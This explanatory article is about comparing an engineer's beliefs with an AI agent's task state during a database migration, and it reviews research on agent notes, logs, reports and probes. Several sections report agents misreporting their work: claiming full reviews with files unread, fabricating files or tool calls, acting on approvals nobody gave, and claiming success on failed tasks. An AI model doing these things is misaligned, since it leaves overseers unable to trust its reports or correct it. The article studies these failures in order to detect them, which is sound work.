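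Notes can also contain things nobody said. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined summaries that agents write for a successor taking over their work. Some contained restrictions nobody had imposed and, more rarely, approvals nobody had given. Successors that received a false approval acted without permission in 11 to 16 of 60 runs in each main test set. In the database move, the most dangerous false note would be "engineer has approved the wipe", so the analyst should trace any approval back to the engineer's own message.

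### The log of actions

The log lists the commands an agent ran and their output. The agent's software normally records it automatically, so it is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account. It also shows what information the agent received, and therefore what it could have known.

An agent can receive information without using it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, hid defects in files that agents had to review. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The log of an agent's context was therefore a good guide to what the agent had no basis for knowing, but agents that had seen all the evidence still failed to report about one defect in six.

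The log also leaves out anything the agent did not do or see, such as a change the engineer made from another computer. Some logs omit tool calls, and an agent might tamper with its log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from one security incident. The log should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit it.

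### Reports and answers to questions

An agent's progress reports are the easiest source to read, but they leave out a great deal. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. That is not alarming in itself, since nobody needs to hear about every file an agent opened. But the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan instead of what they had done, which is more worrying.

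In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with their answers to direct questions. They paused agents at four points in each of 37 coding tasks and asked a total of 4,799 questions about failures, decisions, risks and progress.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The agent, in a separate copy of its session | 93.6% |
| Another model that read the agent's full context | 92.7% |
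| Another model that read everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| Another model that read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |

Asking the agent is clearly better than relying on its reports. In one case, an agent had found that its change could cause a server error for some users, but its progress reports did not convey this. More often, the reports mentioned the subject without enough detail to answer the question.

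Questioning a copy of the session also avoids reactivity, because the questions never enter the original session. The copies made no tool calls, so they had to answer from their context. This is one possible substitute for hiding a person's displays during a freeze probe.

However, Xu and colleagues scored the answers against the recorded session, not the state of the software. The 93.6% therefore shows that agents could retrieve what was in their records, but not that the records were right. Xu and colleagues also excluded questions that the model with the full context could not even partly answer, though this made little difference to the gap between reports and full context.

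Other studies have compared agents' claims with what the agents did. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review tasks and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have reviewed everything or failed to disclose the gap. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work.

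Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the hidden defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted leaving files out missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Other studies have also found agents misreporting their work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents broken tools or unsuitable sources, and found that they typically guessed results, substituted other sources or fabricated files without reporting it. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported that agents overstated the results of their own research in their write-ups. In Tang and colleagues' study of real sessions, agents misreported their work in 22.58% of the episodes, counting only misreports that a developer noticed and challenged.

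### Signals inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns that tend to accompany something of interest, such as a false statement.

*MCAIR* (2026) proposes using internal representations to detect and correct false claims of completion. It compares two yes-or-no judgements: whether the agent completed the task, and whether its report claims that it did. If the agent reports that payments is finished but the check timed out, the first answer is no and the second is yes, so the report is unfaithful.

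Such a warning would be useful, but it would not show what state the agent thinks the payments table is in. A probe might also respond to something that accompanies false reports, such as a difficult task. If a faulty summary led the agent to believe that the check passed, there may be no sign of a conflict to detect. Probing also requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely give. For now, probing is a research method rather than a practical way to read an agent's record.

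### Architectures with explicit beliefs

Some agents store beliefs in a form that a program can read directly. Lindley and colleagues cite work by Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017), who made goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs explicit to support people working with robots. For the database, such a store might contain an entry like this:

checked(payments) = false; source: server log; time: 14:10

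A program could compare this belief with the engineer's answer, and the analyst would not have to infer it from a conversation. In the related belief-desire-intention tradition, an agent also treats an intention as a commitment and does not reconsider it without a reason. Woolford and Suzuki's agents, however, often reopened a settled question after compaction, although nothing about the problem had changed.

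Explicit beliefs have limits as well. The store can hold only the kinds of facts its designers provided for, so it might have an entry for "checked" but none for "the engineer misunderstood the tick". Lindley and colleagues note that researchers have often developed these systems for specific tasks and known teams in controlled settings. An explicit belief can also be false. If a language model writes the entries but does not have to consult them before acting, they may not show what it acts on, as with any other notes it keeps.

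### Checking the job separately

None of these sources can serve as the reference state. If the analyst scored the engineer's answers against the agent's record, a mistake they shared would count as correct. The engineer may also have learned about payments from the agent, in which case a matching answer only repeats the agent's claim.

Having another model read the log does not solve this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions in which the database showed whether the agent had completed the task. Agents claimed success in 36% of the 1,730 failures. Five language models then tried to distinguish these false claims from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. The five models date from 2025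 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but they would still have only an account of the work to judge.

Advani's results also suggest that independent checks may help. False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that checking caused the gap.

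Xu and colleagues' test of whether agents had fixed the software is a good example to follow. They saved a snapshot of the files at each pause, restored the original test files in case the agent had altered them, and ran tests the agent had not seen. For the database, the engineer could save the state of both servers and compare the payments tables with a script the agent did not write and cannot edit. A file called "payments_check_passed" would not be enough evidence, since agents sometimes fabricate files. The server's logs can help show whether a check finished, but only comparing the data shows whether the copy is complete.

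### Four readings of one table

If the analyst asks at 2 pm on the third day whether the payments copy has passed its check, the answer could be different for each source.

| Source | What it contains | Reading | What to use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Copy and check payments", ticked | Passed | Predicting what the agent will skip if it resumes from the plan |
| Log | Two checks, both of which timed out | Never finished | Judging whether the agent's answer matches what it did |
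| Answer | "The payments check is still running" | Still running | Measuring divergence from the engineer |
| Actual state | A new comparison finds 1,200 rows missing | Would fail | Scoring the accuracy of both partners |

The engineer believes that the check has passed. The agent appears to agree if its belief is taken from the plan, but not if it is taken from the agent's answer. The analyst has to choose between these sources before seeing the results, because otherwise they could report either agreement or divergence. The answer is usually the better source for measuring divergence, because the engineer and the agent can respond to the same question about the same moment.

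The plan still matters, because the agent may return to it after the next compaction. The analyst should log the conflict between the plan and the answer as a separate discrepancy within the agent's record. To find out which one the agent would act on, the analyst could copy the session, connect the copy to a disposable server, and see whether the agent waits for the check or starts the wipe.

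## Comparing a person's beliefs with an agent's task state

To compare an engineer's beliefs with those of an AI agent, an analyst has to ask both the same questions and check their answers against the reference state. Few studies have done all of this. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* lists the lack of effective measures as one obstacle to applying the concept to people and AI.

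### Earlier attempts to measure both sides

In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) assessed shared mental models, performance and trust in human-agent teams. According to the review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), they used a simulation to compare all-human teams with teams of two people and one agent, or one person and two agents. Mixed teams needed clearly stated goals and discussion focused on actions. But the researchers could not evaluate the agents' mental models, which limited what they could learn about how the mixed teams thought.

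Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, avoided this problem by fixing the AI's answers in advance. Participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars, with 90 people in each of two phases and ten landings per person. Some groups first used information about satellites, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry to judge whether conditions were safe. Everyone then studied six charts of the proposed trajectory and chose to land or abort. They saw the AI's recommendation only after making this choice, and then made a final decision.

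Srivastava and colleagues treated agreement between the participant and the AI as shared situation awareness. People who saw the background information first made better initial and final judgements and were better at recognising when the AI was likely to be wrong.

In the first phase, the AI was right about every trajectory, so agreeing with it was the same as being right. In the second, it was right about only six of the ten, so a participant who judged every trajectory correctly would have disagreed with it on four. Agreement with an AI is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports accuracy. Because the AI's answers were fixed, it also had no changing task state to compare with the person's beliefs.

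It is easier to measure both sides when both partners are programs. *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* (2019), for example, tracked how far software agents' beliefs overlapped during a task. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication to Completion*, went further and proposed an "Alignment Factor" for simulated software teams of 5 to 17 language-model agents. Each agent has a score for each of its tasks, which starts at 0.3 and can reach 1. When the agent receives a message, the simulator judges how useful it is and adds between 0 and 0.5:

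new alignment = min(1, old alignment + gain)

progress = hours worked × alignment

An agent that works for four hours at an alignment of 0.3 makes 1.2 hours of progress, and at 0.6 it makes 2.4.

Despite its name, the Alignment Factor does not compare what two agents believe. Two agents could both score 0.6 and misunderstand different parts of the task. The score can never fall, so it can't show drift, and the second formula guarantees that better-aligned agents get more done per hour. The simulation is more informative about how much time it takes to stay aligned. On complex tasks, agents that could talk without delay reached a higher average alignment than agents that had to decide whether each message was worth sending (0.65 against 0.55). But the agents that could talk without delay took about 28 hours to finish instead of 25, and spent twice as long communicating.

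### A puzzle for a person and a language model

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a person and a language model could build up an understanding of a shared task. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, but can't see the target. The Helper has to explain by text chat which pieces to use and where to put them.

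Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Half played the Helper and half the Worker. Half of the pairs had a shared view, in which the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four more with the same four pieces in different arrangements, which gave the partners a chance to agree on names for the pieces.

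Pairs with a shared view rebuilt the pattern correctly more often, as Poelitz and colleagues had expected from studies of human pairs. Neither group became significantly more accurate from the first puzzle to the fourth, although the researchers had expected a learning effect because human pairs usually develop short names for things and need fewer corrections over time. With only 20 pairs in each group, the study could have missed a small improvement.

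The chat logs suggest one reason. In one game, a person told the model to rotate a cream piece with horizontal lines, then had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. In another, a person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece.

Human pairs tend to talk more when they can't see each other's work. The human-model pairs used about as many words without a shared view as with one, and they made fewer clarifications and corrections. When the model was the Helper and there was no shared view, its instructions also became shorter over the four puzzles. Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to engage with possible misunderstandings, rather than to growing understanding. Some people adopted the identification numbers the model used for the pieces, even though they then had to remember the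 numbers or ask for a list.

Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, and newer models may do better. The benchmark also scores the finished board but doesn't measure what either partner believes is on it. If the board is wrong, the score can't show whether the Helper thought it was right. An analyst could find out by asking both partners, just before the end, which piece is in each position.

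### Months of work with agents

The puzzle takes half an hour, but Lindley and colleagues followed work that lasted for months. They studied a small scientific team that used agents to analyse biological data, a machine-learning research team that planned its work in two-week cycles, and their own shared repository, which held goals, instructions for agents and 186 meeting transcripts.

The scientific team had an agent ask them structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. Three colleagues gave three different answers to one question, although they all had access to the same notes. The team then discussed the options and agreed on an answer. This resembles a probe, but the colleagues worked through the questions together, so someone with a fourth answer may have deferred to the first speaker instead of giving it.

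Those discussions could also create a new divergence, because much of what the team said to each other never reached the agent's context. The people could reach a shared understanding while the agent kept working from the old one. When colleagues handed over work that an agent had done, they often passed on what it had produced but not why.

People in the machine-learning team believed they shared an objective but interpreted its priorities or success criteria differently, and often did not notice until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could follow. In the researchers' own repository, written goals often stayed the same after the team's thinking had changed, and agents consulted those goals first.

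Lindley and colleagues describe this as a cycle of build, act, drift and rebuild. In the database move, the engineer and the agent build a shared understanding on the first morning, when they agree how to copy and check the tables. They act on it, and their actions change the job. Their understandings of the job then drift apart, perhaps harmlessly, until they rebuild enough common understanding for the next step. The stages can overlap, and rebuilding doesn't require agreement about everything.

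Rebuilding matters most at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a plan, goal or record that may no longer be valid, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Warning signs include an action that is hard to reverse, a transfer of responsibility and a commitment to one interpretation. The engineer could therefore schedule a comparison before wiping the old server, when handing the job to a colleague and when returning after a night away.

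Lindley and colleagues present the three cases as illustrations and have not tested the framework on new work. All three are small, and one is their own. The cases show how divergence can arise in long projects with agents, but not how often it does or whether checks at consequential moments would catch it.

### What developers know about their agents' work

Several studies from 2026 examine how well developers understand what a coding agent has done, which is one side of the comparison. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

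The students then answered up to 12 questions about their own code without being able to look at it. Half the questions tested whether they could recognise what was in the code, and half tested whether they understood what it did. The agent's users had produced more accurate code in less time than the chatbot users, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. When both groups had to extend their code without the agent, the agent's users did not do much better.

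How people reviewed the agent's changes may have affected their scores. Seven users who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who at some point let changes through by sending another prompt. But the first group had scored higher on a quiz before the task, so careful review may not explain the difference. The first group's average was still below the chatbot group's.

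Students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, and students' ratings of their understanding correlated with their scores. Self-ratings may therefore be more useful here than in the research on situation awareness. However, the students worked for less than an hour on a small game, and the questions covered what the code contained, not what the agent had tested or left unfinished.

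*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared what experienced developers asked an agent, what they did themselves and what they could explain afterwards. The types of developer who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. If the engineer works this way, their belief that payments passed its check may rest only on the agent's claim.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to report approving code they did not fully understand. This association between survey answers doesn't show that the demands caused the approvals. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users and found that 12 were worried about losing their understanding of the codebase.

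*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to the payments problem. Participants worked with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers recorded where people looked and what they clicked, to see how they moved from a superficial check to finding and fixing the defect. Because the researchers planted the defects, they knew the reference state. An analyst could add questions about what participants believed before they approved the code.

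### A three-way comparison

The procedure below adapts a freeze probe for an engineer and an agent. It is a proposal based on the studies above. Researchers have tried some of its steps separately, but none of the studies described here included the whole comparison.

**Choosing the items.** The analyst draws questions from five parts of the job, limited to facts that both the engineer and the agent need.

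| Part of the job | Example | Where to find the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Which server should customers use tomorrow? | The engineer's written request |
| Decisions | Who has to approve the wipe? | The message that records the decision |
| Completed work | Did last night's backup finish? | The backup itself |
| Open problems | Which tables are rejecting new records? | A test on the new server |
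| Next steps | What will the new server do at 5 pm? | The server's schedule |

Some people who delegate long projects want to hear about parts of the agent's task state. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals wrote instructions for a long project. One of them wanted the AI to report each day on what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed.

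Asking people about the agent itself is also useful. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, gives the example of a user who might unintentionally send confidential data to another company because they think a coding agent cannot read files that the project's version-control software ignores.

Each question needs a fixed set of answers, including "don't know". The wording should also be neutral, because *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* warns that asking people how trustworthy an AI is may make them more sceptical of it.

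The engineer answers the questions first, with the checklist, logs and chat closed, and before seeing any summary from the agent. Otherwise the comparison may only measure how well the engineer remembers the summary. Srivastava and colleagues likewise recorded people's judgements before revealing the AI's.

The software saves the agent's session when the engineer begins. The analyst opens a copy of that session and asks it the same questions, with its tools switched off so it can't look anything up or change anything. Because only the copy receives the questions, they don't become part of the agent's work. Xu and colleagues' test of copied sessions kept the questions separate in the same way, but it did not compare the copies' answers with a person's.

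Using a fresh copy for each question is safer, because one question may give away the answer to another. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the analyst could put each question to five copies, score the most common answer and note how many copies disagreed. If three copies answer that the payments check is still running and two answer that it timed out, the agent's record is probably ambiguous, which a single copy would not have shown.

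A copy may still correctly report a fact that the working agent would overlook when acting. A direct question about payments prompts the copy to look for them in its context, which the original might not do before it wipes the server. A correct answer therefore shows that the information is available to the agent, but not that the agent will use it.

Someone who has not seen the answers records the reference state for the same moment, using sources that neither partner can edit. The analyst then assigns each item to one of the five outcomes used when comparing two people. If an item depends only on what the partners agreed, such as the meaning of a tick, and they left no record of the agreement, the analyst should score it only for agreement and report it separately.

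### Twelve items from the database move

Suppose the analyst asks the engineer and the agent 12 questions at 2 pm on the third day. Both answer the same six correctly. The table shows the other six.

| Question | Engineer | Agent's copy | Reference state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which time zone do the copied dates use? | Local time | UTC | UTC |
| Which tables are rejecting new records? | None | Refunds | Refunds |
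| What will the new server do at 5 pm? | Nothing | Restart | Restart |
| Who has to approve the wipe? | The finance manager | The engineer | The finance manager |
| Did last night's backup finish? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What is the state of the latest payments check? | Passed | Still running | Timed out |

Only the agent is right about the first three, and only the engineer about the fourth. They make the same error about the backup and different errors about payments. Four scores follow from these counts:

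engineer's accuracy = (6 + 1) / 12 = 7/12 ≈ 0.58

agent's accuracy = (6 + 3) / 12 = 9/12 = 0.75

agreement = (6 + 1) / 12 = 7/12 ≈ 0.58

shared accuracy = 6/12 = 0.50

The engineer's one correct answer was to the question about approval, which only the engineer got right. The one answer they agreed on was about the backup, and both got it wrong. The engineer's accuracy score and the agreement score are equal by coincidence.

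The analyst needs the answers item by item, because the two accuracy scores don't determine how much correct knowledge the partners share. If one partner answers 7 of 12 items correctly and the other answers 9, both are right about at least four items (7 + 9 − 12) and at most seven.

The agent's higher score is weak evidence that it knows the job better. On four items, exactly one partner was right, and on three of those it was the agent. If each partner were equally likely to be right on such items, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance more than half the time. The agent's three errors matter more than its total score because they concern the approval, the backup and the payments check, all of which are reasons not to wipe the server that evening.

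### Repairing each pattern

When only the agent is right, the engineer needs the missing information and the evidence for it. The analyst should also ask why the engineer didn't already have it. If the agent chose the time zone and mentioned that choice only in a long log, its reports may need a short list of the decisions it made on its own.

Where only the engineer is right, the engineer should put the correction in the standing instructions that the agent's software loads at every step, because a remark in the chat may disappear when the software shortens the history. The analyst can then question a new copy of the agent after the software next shortens the history. One successful reply is not enough, since the person working with GPT-4.1 had to correct it twice about the same puzzle piece.

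If the engineer and the agent have made the same error, talking to each other won't correct it. The engineer needs to run a new backup and find out where the false belief came from. If it came from the agent's morning report, the engineer also needs to check the other claims in that report.

When the engineer and the agent have made different errors, neither can correct the other. The engineer should postpone the wipe, compare the payments tables directly and give the agent the result. If the engineer accepted the agent's answer, both would believe the check was still running and wait for a result that would never come.

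All these repairs change what the partners believe, so the analyst should save the original answers first and record the time of each correction.

### Ways the comparison can mislead

The agent knows the job and can write questions in seconds, but it will tend to ask about things in its record. In the example, if the agent had chosen only the nine items it was right about, it would have scored 9/9 and the engineer 6/9. Only the engineer would seem to have anything to learn, and the problems with the approval, the backup and the payments check would not have come up.

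An agent can still help write questions if someone else decides what they cover. Balepur and colleagues had language models write wrong answers and fill in question templates, but the researchers chose the question types and reviewed all the models' questions by hand. They also asked two students to answer 12 questions without seeing the code. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away. To check for the same problem, an analyst could give the database questions to a colleague who has not worked on the move.

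Suppose the engineer reads the log before answering and changes "passed" to "timed out". Their accuracy rises to 8/12, but the score no longer shows what they would have believed when they started the wipe. One solution is to ask twice, first with everything closed and then with the log available. The second answer measures whether the engineer can find the truth when prompted. Only the first measures belief, so it is the one to compare with the agent's copy, which has no tools.

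Free-text answers need someone to decide whether they match, and a language model may be too lenient. It might treat "payments is fine" and "payments is nearly through" as the same answer. If the judge wrongly matches a proportion f of the five real disagreements in the example, the expected agreement is:

measured agreement = (7 + 5f) / 12

If f is 0.4, two of the five disagreements disappear and agreement rises from 7/12 to 9/12. To estimate f, the analyst can give the judge pairs of answers that look alike but differ in one crucial fact, such as "copied and checked" and "copied but not checked". The judge should not know which partner gave which answer.

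Narrow questions make judging easier. Balepur and colleagues broke the requirements for their game into 15 simple rules and had a language model decide whether 20 students' programs met them. Its decisions agreed almost perfectly with a researcher's (a kappa of 0.96). The model was judging program code, so this result doesn't show that a model would be as reliable at matching statements of belief. Fixed answers remove the need for such matching, but they can miss a misunderstanding that fits none of the options. An open question at the end, such as "What else should we know before the wipe?", would give both partners a chance to reveal one.

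### When one person supervises several agents

All these difficulties grow when the engineer runs several agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly run AI coding sessions in parallel, most commonly three at once. The developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was working on what.

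A supervisor cannot realistically read everything a coding agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which agents produced between 34 and 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. One agent can write six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and a supervisor of three agents falls behind three times as quickly.

Answering questions takes up the engineer's time, while questioning copies of the agents does not. At 15 seconds a question, 12 questions take three minutes, so two rounds a day for each of three agents would take 18 minutes, plus the time needed to get back to work. Many people would start clicking through the questions without thinking about them. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents preferred agents to check in at key milestones, and another two preferred check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened.

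A lighter version would question the copies every hour and use a script, where possible, to compare their answers with the reference state. The engineer would answer two or three questions per agent, only at consequential moments. At least one should ask which agent is responsible for a particular table, because an engineer who has confused two sessions may give answers that are correct for the other session. This version would miss many of the engineer's mistaken beliefs but would focus on those that someone is about to act on.

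Better displays may also reduce the burden. Long and colleagues built a tool that helps developers plan parallel tasks, records what each agent does and shows which agents need attention. In short coding tasks, 16 developers completed work 63% faster with it than with their usual tools and reported better situation awareness. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

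The developers rated their own awareness, so the ratings can't show whether they knew more about what the agents had done. A follow-up could stop the work partway through, hide the dashboard and ask developers about each agent's task state. If those who had used the dashboard felt better informed but answered no more accurately than those who hadn't, it would have increased only their confidence.
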